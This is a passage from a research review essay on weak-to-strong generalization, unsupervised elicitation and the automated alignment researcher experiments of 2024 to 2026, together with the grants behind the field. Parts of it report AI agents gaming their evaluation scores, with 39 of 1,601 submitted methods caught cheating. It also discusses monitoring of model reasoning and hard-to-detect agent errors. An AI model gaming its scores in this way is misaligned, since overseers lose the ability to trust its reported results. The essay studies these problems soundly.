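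The last version is limited evidence about weak labels, because the student was trained for the quality directly as well as learning it from its teacher. Pawelczyk and colleagues did not give the same extra training to a student with an ordinary teacher, which would have shown how much the better teacher contributed. When the teacher had 70 million parameters, the student's advantage in robustness to altered inputs disappeared once both models had the extra training.

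Students were always worse than their teachers on privacy. The extraction test recovered 18% of the target text from the ordinary teacher and 45% from its student. Privacy training for the teacher reduced the teacher's figure to 14% but the student's only to 44%. Giving the student privacy training as well reduced its figure to 26%. The student was the larger model, and larger models generally memorise more. It was also trained on different emails from the teacher, so developers can protect those emails only when they train the student.

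### What a better method cannot fix

Many of these failures come from particular methods. Contrastive text prevented most of the forgetting from plain imitation, retraining helped with skewed data, and intermediate teachers reduced the mistakes from conflicting goals. These remedies may not transfer to other models. For example, a method discovered by AI agents failed on a production model. Such failures don't rule out better remedies, however.

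The labels impose a more basic limit on any method, including refinement, RAVEN and bootstrapping. A method that uses only weak labels, unlabelled data and a pretrained student will produce the same result whatever the correct answers are. Li and Cai proved that developers may therefore be unable to tell help from harm, but their proof covers only students that respond linearly to their labels.

Two bounds show how much the missing information matters. Suppose the teacher's squared error is 0.04 and the misfit is 0.01. Under the assumptions of the misfit theorem, the student's error is at most 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. Without those assumptions, Osooli and colleagues' bound allows an error of up to (√0.04 + √0.01)² = 0.09, more than twice the teacher's.

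Methods that succeed with weak labels therefore depend on an assumption beyond the labels themselves. Somerstep and colleagues' alternative converges under the assumption that the student's concepts already include the right behaviour and that the teacher's version of it is recognisable. Most other methods assume that pretraining has made the student tend towards correct answers. This is plausible for familiar tasks, where researchers can confirm it with correct answers. For work that nobody can check, developers would have to rely on an assumption they could not test.

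## 2024 to 2026: the agenda at Anthropic and OpenAI

If a strong model already tends towards correct answers after pretraining, developers may not need weak labels. Former members of the Superalignment team pursued this possibility after moving to Anthropic. They widened the research question from how a model learns from weak labels to how developers can draw out, by any method, what it learned in pretraining.

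The later work at Anthropic was partly a return to an older problem, since Collin Burns had worked on a version of this question before he joined OpenAI. In 2022 he and three colleagues published contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe to tell true statements from false ones without any labels. CCS looks for a direction in the model's activations along which a statement and its opposite get confident, opposite scores. OpenAI's page for his 2024 talk lists both "extreme forms" of weak-to-strong generalization and unsupervised methods for honesty among his interests.

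Weak-to-strong generalization was also a small part of Anthropic's work. Anthropic published about 40 posts on its alignment blog between June 2025 and July 2026, and only three dealt directly with training a strong model on weak labels or no labels. Many of the others were about testing and auditing models.

### Training without labels

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) dropped the weak teacher. The group, which included Burns and Jan Leike, described this as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization in which researchers ignore the weak supervision. PGR is measured from the weak teacher's performance, so they instead compared the model's accuracy with the accuracy it reached when trained on correct labels.

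In their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), a pretrained model labels a set of examples and then trains on its own labels. ICM looks for labels that fit together, using this score:

U = α · P − I

P is the mutual predictability of the labels. The researchers hide one label at a time, show the model all the other labelled examples, and take the logarithm of the probability it gives to the hidden label. P is the sum of these logarithms. I is the number of logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem that are both labelled true, and α sets the balance between P and I.

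The paper illustrates the score with two pairs of opposite statements. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether hacking a program's tests or writing correct code is more harmless. Exactly one statement in each pair must logically be true. A model given the label that honesty is more harmless than lying will also predict that correct code is more harmless than hacking, so labelling both of those statements true gives a high score. Labelling honesty and hacking as the more harmless options gives a lower score because neither label helps to predict the other.

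Nobody can try every combination of labels for thousands of examples, so ICM builds up a set gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight, and removes any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, favouring those with a logical connection to examples it has already labelled.
3. It gives this example the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others. If this creates a contradiction, it chooses the consistent combination with the highest score.
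4. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less often as the search goes on.

The last rule helps the search escape a poor early set of labels. With the paper's settings, ICM accepts a change that lowers U by 5 about 61% of the time at the first step and about 2% of the time after a thousand steps. It can also relabel examples. In one test, starting with eight wrong labels reduced the final accuracy only moderately.

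The researchers tested ICM on Meta's Llama 3 models. The models had to judge solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), judge answers to questions that people often get wrong (TruthfulQA), pick the better of two chatbot responses (Alpaca), and guess which of two blog posts a man had written. The table gives percentage accuracy. The reference labels are correct answers, except on Alpaca, where each is one human rater's judgement.

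| Task | ICM | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 | – |

The blog task comes closest to the problem of supervising a superhuman model, because five human annotators averaged only 60% on it. ICM did nearly as well on this task as training on correct labels. The Alpaca result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers scored the models against the majority view of four people. ICM therefore outperformed a single rater's noisy labels, not careful human supervision.

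Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used the method to train chatbots. In June 2025, *Unsupervised Elicitation* reported that an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku did better than a similar one trained with human labels. In a later revision, which used the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, the unsupervised assistant only matched its human-supervised counterpart on average, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. A reward model that Anthropic used in production scored the assistants, so the test measured agreement with the company's existing standards.

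ICM can only find concepts that already stand out to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this by inventing a preference for poems that mention the sun and asking Llama which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. It therefore cannot teach a model what a particular person or company wants, and its inventors still expected people to write the task description or principles and check how the model had interpreted them.

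### Simpler methods and harder tests

Two follow-up studies, both co-written by Fabien Roger, one of the original authors, made the results look less remarkable. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM mattered in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. They first put a few examples with random labels in the prompt, which alone recovered between 53% and 93% of the gap between asking the model directly and prompting it with many correctly labelled examples. A pretrained model can infer the kind of task and the answer format even from examples with wrong labels.

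A simple combination of two steps closed nearly all of the remaining gap. The researchers fed the model's predictions back to it as examples for the next round and removed contradictions each time. This recovered 83% to 100% of the gap with prompting and 91% to 99% with fine-tuning. Matching the results of a couple of thousand correct labels is therefore quite easy on these benchmarks.

With around 30,000 training examples, correct labels raised accuracy by about ten more points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly stayed the same or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues suggested that a larger set of correct labels teaches the model something new instead of only drawing out what it knows. They had not tested ICM at that size, and they had trouble getting it to work even with the original code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to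 about 46% before it had finished labelling 256 examples.

They also found a leak in the TruthfulQA test. The rule for removing contradictions used the benchmark's own answers, because it required any two responses with the same correct label to get the same predicted label. If the model recognised one response as obviously false, the rule could lead it to label several others correctly. ICM's 90.9% on that benchmark was therefore not fully unsupervised.

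*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a reason why such different procedures give similar results. It proposes that ICM, repeated self-labelling and debate all search for the set of answers that is most likely, taken together, under the pretrained model. This amounts to a preference for simple explanations, where the pretrained model determines what counts as simple. A common misconception may be as simple as the truth by this measure, and Shrivastava and colleagues warned that their methods could fail where people's mistaken beliefs are consistent and prominent.

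Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested for failures of that kind. They compared several unsupervised methods and probes trained on correct labels for easy problems. In the first test, they added a sentence to each mathematics problem in which a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. In another test, which asked whether political statements were factually correct, most methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

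The second test used sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. Real monitoring data would contain very few malicious examples, so the researchers made the training data 99% or 100% safe. Only a probe trained on an easy labelled dataset then scored above 0.75 on ROC AUC. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 with a smaller one. The third test mixed mathematics with political value judgements that have no correct answer. The methods were about as confident about politics as about mathematics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account, adds that repeated self-labelling ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

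Canavan and colleagues used repeated self-labelling as a stand-in for ICM that takes less compute, and they did not test fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong method. Their results still raise serious concerns about unsupervised elicitation in general. Developers would use it where they have no correct answers to check against, so they might not notice that it had picked up the wrong concept.

### Agents work on the problem

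In OpenAI's 2023 plan, weak-to-strong generalization was a possible way to align an automated alignment researcher. By April 2026, researchers at Anthropic were instead using automated alignment researchers (AARs) to work on weak-to-strong generalization. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen and colleagues, describes the experiment. The group included Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had both co-written the 2023 weak-to-strong paper.

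The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat (half a billion parameters), and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base (four billion). The main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred, the kind of judgement on which OpenAI's students had recovered the least performance. The researchers chose small models so that each training run would take less than two hours. They allowed any method of drawing out the student's ability, including methods that did not depend on generalizing from weak labels.

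To set a human baseline, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods:

- training on the teacher's labels;
- training only on its confident labels;
- unsupervised elicitation;
- training the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one judge.

Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days. Each had its own workspace, the code for the human baselines and a way to submit predictions for scoring. The agents chose their own experiments, posted findings to a shared forum and exchanged code. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97, so the student almost matched its strong ceiling. The work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

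The agents had more time and more freedom than the humans. Two people working eight hours a day would have put in about 112 hours in a week, a seventh of the agents' total. The humans were also tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and start from the humans' code. The experiment is better evidence that agents can search widely at low cost than that they are better researchers hour for hour.

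The agents did best when each started with a different research direction. Wen and colleagues gave each agent on the first team a vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. A second team of nine had no assigned directions and soon converged on a few ideas, especially training the student on its own predictions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the second team still reached a PGR of somewhat less than 0.7, almost three times the human baseline. With only one team in each condition, chance may account for part of the difference between the teams.

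In development runs, agents did worse when given more detailed instructions. When the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing, agents rushed untested ideas into full experiments. Agents that planned their own work tended to check an idea with a small test first.

### The methods they found

Wen and colleagues described five of the agents' methods in detail:

| Method | PGR | Main idea |
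|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | 0.93 | Favour weak labels that agree with a CCS probe, then adjust the student so that the order of the two responses does not affect its answer. |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | Correct the weak labels using the strong model's own opinion. |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Train on the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the strong model's representation. |
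| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Train first on the teacher's most confident labels, then on all of them. |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Make the labels less certain on examples from which the student learns little. |

Anthropic later tried the EM posterior method on a much larger model. EM, or expectation-maximization, is an old statistical procedure that alternates between guessing missing information and updating a model with those guesses. In this method, the missing information is which response people really preferred.

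The method first has the untrained strong model compare each pair of responses, using several wordings and both orders. Three wordings and two orders give six comparisons. Their average shows which response the model favours, and their spread shows how consistent they are.

Next, the method estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong on different kinds of example. It has no correct labels, so it looks for error rates that would make the teacher's actual labels most probable, given the teacher's confidence and the strong model's opinions. It then combines the two sources using Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. On examples like this one, the teacher picks B 40% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better. The odds in favour of A are:

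(0.8 × 0.4) : (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.32 : 0.14

The new label therefore gives A a probability of about 70%. If the teacher were more reliable and picked B 10% of the time when A is better and 90% of the time when B is better, A's probability would fall to about 31%.

The student then trains on the corrected labels. Its predictions replace the untrained model's, and the method estimates the teacher's errors again and updates the labels. It does this twice. At test time, the student answers without the teacher.

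The method works only if the strong model's initial predictions contain useful information. ICM relies on the same assumption, and so does the best method in the table, because it uses the CCS probe that Burns had helped invent four years earlier.

Some of the other ideas are less new than they may seem. Wen and colleagues gave overlap density as an example of an "alien" idea, but Shin and colleagues had published work on selecting data by overlap density in 2024. One of the human baselines trains on confident labels, and the MDL curriculum mainly adds a second round of training on all the data, yet it scored about three times the best human result. The second round may account for the gap, but careful tuning and repeated scoring could also explain a good part of it.

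### How far the results carried over

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and received a PGR calculated on the test data each time. A test set gives a fair estimate only if researchers have not used it to choose their method. Suppose 100 methods all have a true PGR of 0.50, and random error moves each measurement by a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 100 scores will typically be about 0.63. The agents could also build on methods that had scored well, so later ones increasingly fitted the test questions.

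The test data included questions from unfamiliar sources, but this did not solve the problem because the agents received scores on those too. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that the test set had in effect become a validation set, which researchers use to make choices during development. The agents also gamed the scoring in ways none of the researchers had predicted, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. The 0.97 figure is therefore probably too high, though nobody has measured by how much.

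The researchers also tested two of the agents' methods on judging mathematics and code, adjusting the settings but not the methods themselves. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline for code. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's initial predictions, which were much less accurate for code. The mathematics results in particular make it unlikely that the agents had only fitted the original test.

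When the researchers tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the score rose by only half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as EM posterior, whose PGR of 0.78 was well below the record. They thought it failed because Sonnet's initial preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked the model only for a one-word choice, and letting it reason first might have produced clearer preferences.

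The Decoder wrote in the headline of *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the results had "vanished in production". That is fair for the one method tested, but a single failed transfer is little evidence about the agents' other ideas. The failure does show why developers can't assume that a method that succeeds on small models will also work on the models they sell.

### Fixing known failures

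Anthropic's next experiment moved away from weak labels. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to fix in small open models, including deception, flattery, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents could not use a stronger model to write the training data. Nearly all their methods relied on the target model's own outputs and simple rules, so they still largely drew out behaviour the model could already produce.

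The researchers improved on the April experiment by giving agents several benchmarks to work on and hiding another from them. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten problems, the agents' top method improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. The gains also appeared in models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly persisted when another AI system tested the models in open-ended conversations. A monitor and a full review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 submitted methods, none of which the researchers reported as best.

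For comparison, 28 safety researchers supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method outperformed the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues did not treat the results as a direct comparison.

Assigned starting directions had seemed very important in April but mattered less this time. Giving an agent a human idea to start with did not improve its results, and neither did giving five agents different human ideas. The later agents used a newer model and began with a shared survey of the literature, which may have given them enough different ideas to try.

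One part of the study came close to OpenAI's old plan of having each AI system align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. However, the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet chose its methods using the same kind of audit that produced the final score. The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index of AI capabilities, which makes this a much easier case than the wide gaps OpenAI simulated in 2023.

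### Research that is hard to check

Agents had a clear score to improve in both experiments. In May 2026, four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argued in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) that tasks with such a score are the easy part of automating alignment. They were concerned with work that has no clear standard of success and that people tend to judge wrongly, such as deciding what a set of honesty tests implies about how a model will behave after release. If people train agents on their own flawed judgements of such work, the agents will learn to make mistakes that people don't notice.

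This could happen without any agent trying to deceive anyone. Human researchers make mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues gave several reasons to expect an agent's mistakes to be harder to find. Training for human approval removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make unfamiliar kinds of mistake, and they can produce more work than people have time to read.

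Their other main concern was combining many results into one judgement about safety. Suppose ten papers each support the conclusion that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if every paper depends on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is 10%. Agents with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions.

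Bowkis and colleagues cited the April experiment as an example of the current stage, in which people choose a measure such as the PGR and agents try to raise it. At a later stage, agents would propose research problems and measures themselves. A hidden flaw in a measure would then affect all the work that used it.

Anthropic agreed that most alignment problems are less tidy than the weak-to-strong problem, which it had chosen partly for its tidiness. It suggested that if agents found a method that worked across many subjects, developers could use that method to train agents to judge vaguer work, such as planning a research project. But Bowkis and colleagues argued that nobody can measure generalization to a task without being able to judge performance on it. To know whether the method had worked on vaguer tasks, developers would need either a theory that reliably predicts generalization or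 scalable oversight good enough to check the results. No theory can yet do this for language models. The objection seems right on this point, and more successes on checkable tasks would not answer it.

### What OpenAI did instead

OpenAI seems to have published little or nothing new on weak-to-strong generalization after the 2024 conference version of its paper. In November 2026, the posts at the top of its alignment blog were about choosing data for safety tests and the need for stronger safeguards. OpenAI may still be working on the problem privately, but its public research on supervising AI has moved to other topics.

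Maja Trębacz, who co-wrote the former Superalignment team's 2024 paper on using models to find bugs, continued this work at OpenAI through AI code review, a practical form of scalable oversight. In her talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) said that an AI reviewer now checked every proposed change to the company's internal code. More than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments were positive. Reviews were considerably better when the model could search the whole codebase instead of only the changed lines. Positive reactions show that the comments were useful, but not how many serious errors the reviewer missed. The same underlying model both wrote and reviewed code, so it may sometimes have missed its own mistakes.

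Monitoring was also on the agenda. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* described a team that watches what the company's coding agents do and studies how to use human interventions to train later models. The advertisement does not mention weak-to-strong generalization. OpenAI has also studied monitoring of the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Korbak and other researchers, including Bowen Baker, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, warned that such monitoring works only if a model cannot control what it writes in that reasoning. OpenAI reported that current reasoning models struggle to control it, which is good for monitoring as long as that remains true.

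The rise of reasoning models may help explain the change. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki recalled that OpenAI had its first convincing results with them in mid-2023, around the time it formed the Superalignment team. The weak-to-strong experiment used pretrained models that answered without visible reasoning. Once models wrote out long chains of thought and acted as agents, supervisors had much more to inspect.

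OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a newer method that trains a model to admit when it has broken an instruction or taken an unintended shortcut. Manas Joglekar, another author of the weak-to-strong paper, helped develop it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, by Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports further results and an early comparison with monitoring a model's reasoning.

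Confessions could reveal problems that a human supervisor would have missed, but somebody still has to decide whether a confession is true. In *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a discussion of the method, one commenter expected confessions to help with early advanced systems but not much with superhuman ones. The commenter argued that when a model says it did nothing wrong, checking that statement can be as hard as checking the original work.

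## December 2023 to 2026: how much of the research the grants and code explain

OpenAI released the paper, the code and the call for grant applications on the same day, 14 December 2023. Researchers who took up the problem afterwards could have been responding to any of the three, to OpenAI's fame, or to the problem's similarity to something they already studied. The grant money can explain only so much of the research, because applications stayed open until 18 February 2024 and the earliest known award came in April.

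### Papers that came before the money

At least four related papers from outside OpenAI appeared before applications closed. Hase, Bansal and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of North Carolina published the earliest, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, in January 2024. They described OpenAI's study as concurrent work, so they had probably started before they could read it, and they wrote their own code. The grants and the released code therefore contributed nothing to their paper, and OpenAI's paper probably contributed little.

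The other three came out in February. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, by a group at Beijing Jiaotong University, appeared on 1 February, seven weeks after OpenAI's paper. The group called it a follow-up study. On 6 February, Guo and colleagues at Huawei and the University of Sydney posted their work on images. *Superfiltering*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at the University of Maryland and the Chinese technology company Ping An, used a small model to choose the training data for a larger one.

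Grant money can hardly explain the papers of the next few months either. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* appeared on 24 May, and *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) in the same month. Theorists rarely go from an idea to a finished proof and experiments in six weeks. This also applies to Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan's May paper, even though it acknowledges a grant.

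The hope of a grant is harder to rule out as a motive for the early papers. All 2,700 applicants had a reason to sketch a project that winter, and a finished paper would have strengthened an application. There is no direct evidence that any of the early authors were motivated by the grants. But if the call led people to start projects, it could have influenced many more researchers than the 50 who won.

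### Counting the papers

At least 18 papers from 2024, 18 from 2025 and 10 from 2026 have "weak-to-strong" or a close variant in the title. These counts come from web searches and the reference lists of later papers.

These counts are minimums, and the 2026 count is probably the least complete, because few later papers have had time to cite that year's work. The lower figure for 2026 is therefore weak evidence that interest has declined. The level count from 2024 to 2025 may be more informative, because AI safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences roughly doubled over the same period. Weak-to-strong generalization may therefore have become a smaller part of a growing field.

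Titles are also a poor guide to subject. A search for "weak-to-strong" misses *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) because of the added "S". It also misses Li and Cai's paper on choosing teachers, which doesn't have the phrase in its title. *Aligner* (2024) originally had "Weak-to-Strong Correction" in its title but no longer does. *A transfer learning framework* seems to be the same paper that others cite as "A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization", so a count by title would include it twice. *Superfiltering* has the phrase but is about saving money on training data, not about supervising a model that knows more than its teacher.

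A count of papers also overstates how many people work on the topic, because one group can write several. Wei Yao of Renmin University of China co-wrote at least four, including *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) and *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025).

By 2026 some researchers were using the phrase "weak-to-strong" for a different goal. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a small model that is good at mathematics helps train a larger general one. The larger model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 38.9% to 56.5%, above the small model's 51.8%. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) guides a large model using the changes that training made to a small one, but a program that checks answers still supplies the reward. *Allspark* (2026)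 trains a weak teacher once and then applies it to several strong models without changing them. All three aim to make capable models more cheaply. That is a good reason to study weak teachers, but it has little to do with the problem OpenAI set out to solve, and it would attract researchers even without alignment grants.

Citations give a rough idea of how widely people read the original paper by Burns and colleagues. AMiner, an academic search engine, counted 267 by about the middle of 2025, a year and a half after the paper appeared. Many of these will be passing mentions, and the count doesn't distinguish interest in the experiment from interest in whatever OpenAI publishes.

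Only three of the 36 or more papers from 2024 and 2025, about one in twelve, have a known connection to a Fast Grant. The true share is probably higher, since nobody seems to have checked every paper's acknowledgements, but it would have to be several times higher for the grants to account for most of the research.

### What researchers reused

Some researchers did build on OpenAI's code. Lang and colleagues at Alibaba started from it and kept its default settings. They used up to 20,000 examples from each dataset and ran everything on one machine with eight graphics processors. EleutherAI also took part of its code from OpenAI.

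Far more researchers reused OpenAI's experimental design than its software. The Beijing group turned SciQ into yes-or-no questions as OpenAI had, but promised to release its own code, and Guo's team published its own. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports PGR on mathematics problems, which OpenAI's code doesn't cover. All of these researchers could have got the three training runs and the formula for PGR from OpenAI's paper. Theorists, who wrote much of the later work, had no use for the code except in an occasional experiment.

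Activity around the repository had almost stopped by January 2026. SourcePulse recorded seven new stars in 90 days, and no new problem reports or proposed changes in the previous month. At least ten more papers on the subject appeared that year. The code may have helped people start in 2024, when the Beijing and EleutherAI groups were choosing their tasks, but it can't have kept the research going.

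The code's effect is hard to estimate more exactly because OpenAI published the code and the paper together. If the code had come out six months later, a jump in the number of experiments would have been visible. The best evidence now would be a survey of which papers' code derives from OpenAI's, but no such survey seems to exist.

### Researchers who already had the tools

Machine-learning researchers had been training one model on another's answers for years. In knowledge distillation, they train a small model on a large model's answers, usually because the small one is cheaper to run. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) describes weak-to-strong generalization as the same arrangement with the weaker model as the teacher. It also calls OpenAI's study very preliminary, with much left to explore. A familiar method with many open questions is attractive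 to researchers who already work on distillation.

The work by Guo's team was a short step from earlier research. Their survey of that research is almost entirely about teacher and student models, and includes a 2018 study in which the two models were the same size and a 2020 study that added unlabelled images. In one of their own tests, the team used ResNet20, an image classifier that scored 68.9%, to help train the larger ResNet56, which also saw the correct labels. ResNet56 scored 72.9% without help, 73.8% with ordinary distillation (a method from 2015), 73.9% with OpenAI's confidence loss and 74.2% with Guo's version of that loss. A weaker teacher could therefore already help a stronger student with the 2015 method, and the new methods added less than half a point. The team also tested its loss on a standard problem in the study of noisy labels, in which researchers deliberately mislabel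 some pictures, for example by labelling trucks as cars.

Other groups used methods from their own fields. The Beijing researchers used bagging and boosting, two textbook ways to combine weak models. Lang's team at Alibaba borrowed a method for smoothing labels from semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains on both labelled and unlabelled data. They pointed out that the confidence loss is related to a key technique in that field.

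The theorists did much the same. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) extends the misfit theorem to students whose available functions don't form a convex set. It uses an old method of splitting a model's error into a systematic part and a part that depends on the particular training data. Xu, Yao and colleagues found that a student is more likely to outperform its teacher if it comes close to the average of all the teachers that training might have produced.

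The affiliations fit this account. Three of the four papers posted before the deadline had authors at Chinese institutions, a high proportion even for a field in which China's output is growing quickly. According to ETO's *AI safety*, a page of publication data from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, China accounted for 12% of the world's AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 and the United States for 21%. Over the same period, China's yearly output grew by 365% and that of the United States by 66%. Four papers are too few to support a strong conclusion, but none of the known Fast Grants went to any of their authors' institutions.

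It is harder to tell how many of these authors were new to alignment, though their earlier publications would show it. Hase and colleagues presented their work as part of the scalable oversight problem and cited a 2016 paper on it, so they knew the field. The Beijing group reproduced a slide from a talk Leike had given in January 2023, but its members may have found it while writing. Guo's team worked on computer vision, and *Superfiltering* gives lower cost as its reason for using a small model. At least some of the first people to respond seem to have come from neighbouring subjects, as Burns had hoped.

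Familiarity with distillation and noisy labels explains which researchers could join quickly, but not why they all joined in early 2024. Both subjects had been popular for years, yet Guo's team still called training a strong model with a weak one "relatively uncharted", so something else must have drawn these researchers to the problem.

### The paper and OpenAI's name

OpenAI's paper is the obvious candidate to explain the later research. Yao and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it had set off a wave of research, and they listed about 30 later papers. Papers often open with such a claim, so it is modest evidence of what motivated the work. The later papers' titles are slightly stronger evidence, since several early ones used OpenAI's new term "superalignment".

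sevdeawesome, who compiled the early reading list, thought the paper's results were not groundbreaking in themselves. Its main value, in this view, was to turn a vague worry about future systems into something people could test. I find no better description of what the later papers have in common, because they share OpenAI's question and its way of keeping score much more often than its methods or models.

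OpenAI's paper would probably have had less effect if it had come from an unknown laboratory. Few people would have heard about it so soon, and an unknown laboratory could not have produced the result that drew the headlines, which used GPT-4 as the student. The nearest comparison is Hase's paper, which asked a similar question a month later with open models. Comparing the attention the two papers received would be suggestive at best, since they also differ in their set-up and in how directly they address alignment.

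OpenAI's continued support explains less of the research than its name did at the start. The company dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024 and published little or nothing more on the subject afterward, yet at least 18 papers appeared in 2025. If researchers had mainly wanted to work on whatever OpenAI was backing, many should have left the subject when OpenAI did.

The dates and the code reuse suggest that the paper's formulation of the problem explains more of the research than the grants or the code do. Researchers already had most of the tools to work on it, and OpenAI's fame probably helped it spread faster. The code saved some people a few weeks. The grants came too late to start the research, but they helped pay for part of the theory.

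### How to measure what the grants did

None of this shows how the grants affected their recipients. A recipient might have written the same papers anyway, perhaps a year later. Comparing recipients with rejected applicants would not show the effect either, because OpenAI presumably chose the stronger researchers, who would have published more than the others even without the money.

A better method is to compare the applicants who barely won with those who barely lost. Suppose OpenAI scored every application and funded the top 50. The applicants ranked 51st to 100th should be fairly similar to the winners, so a large difference between the two groups' later work would probably come from the grant. OpenAI would need to release the scores, proposed topics and names, at least to a researcher who agreed to keep them private. It does not appear to have shared them with anyone.

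Even with those records, the answer would be rough. Suppose there were 50 people in each group, and 50% of the winners and 30% of the near-misses went on to publish on the problem they had proposed. The 20-point difference would have a standard error of nearly 10 points, so it could barely be distinguished from chance. An effect half that size could not be. Comparing only people who proposed work on weak-to-strong generalization would make both groups smaller.

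This comparison would also miss any effect the announcement had on winners and losers alike. If 200 unsuccessful applicants carried out their projects with other money, the programme could have had a large effect that the comparison would measure as zero. Surveying rejected applicants about what they did next, and whether they had planned it before the call, would help detect such an effect, though the answers would have been more reliable in 2024 than now.

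### Who pays for this research now

The closest successor in size is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in July 2025. Its total funding has reached £27 million (UK AISI, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*), of which about £5.6 million came from OpenAI (OpenAI, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*). In April 2026, OpenAI also opened a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers (OpenAI, 2026). The AI safety non-profit FAR.AI describes its awards on its *Grantmaking* page.

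| Scheme | Selection | Terms | Weak-to-strong generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants | 50 awards from 2,700 applicants | $100,000 to $2 million for one to two years | First on the list of priorities |
| Alignment Project | 60 awards from more than 800 applications | Usually £50,000 to £1 million, with optional computing and expert help | Not named |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Open call | Stipend, computing and a mentor for just under five months | Not named |
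| FAR.AI grants | Only researchers whom experts nominate | Paid from a $12 million grant by Open Philanthropy | Subject of one award |

The FAR.AI award went to Nicholas Tomlin at the University of California, Berkeley. He proposed to use weak-to-strong generalization to explain the decisions of superhuman AI systems, starting with games such as chess and Go. Like Ho in St. Louis, he chose an area where machines already beat people. FAR.AI's scheme is much less open to newcomers than the Fast Grants were, because applicants need a nomination. FAR.AI said it planned to invite public proposals later.

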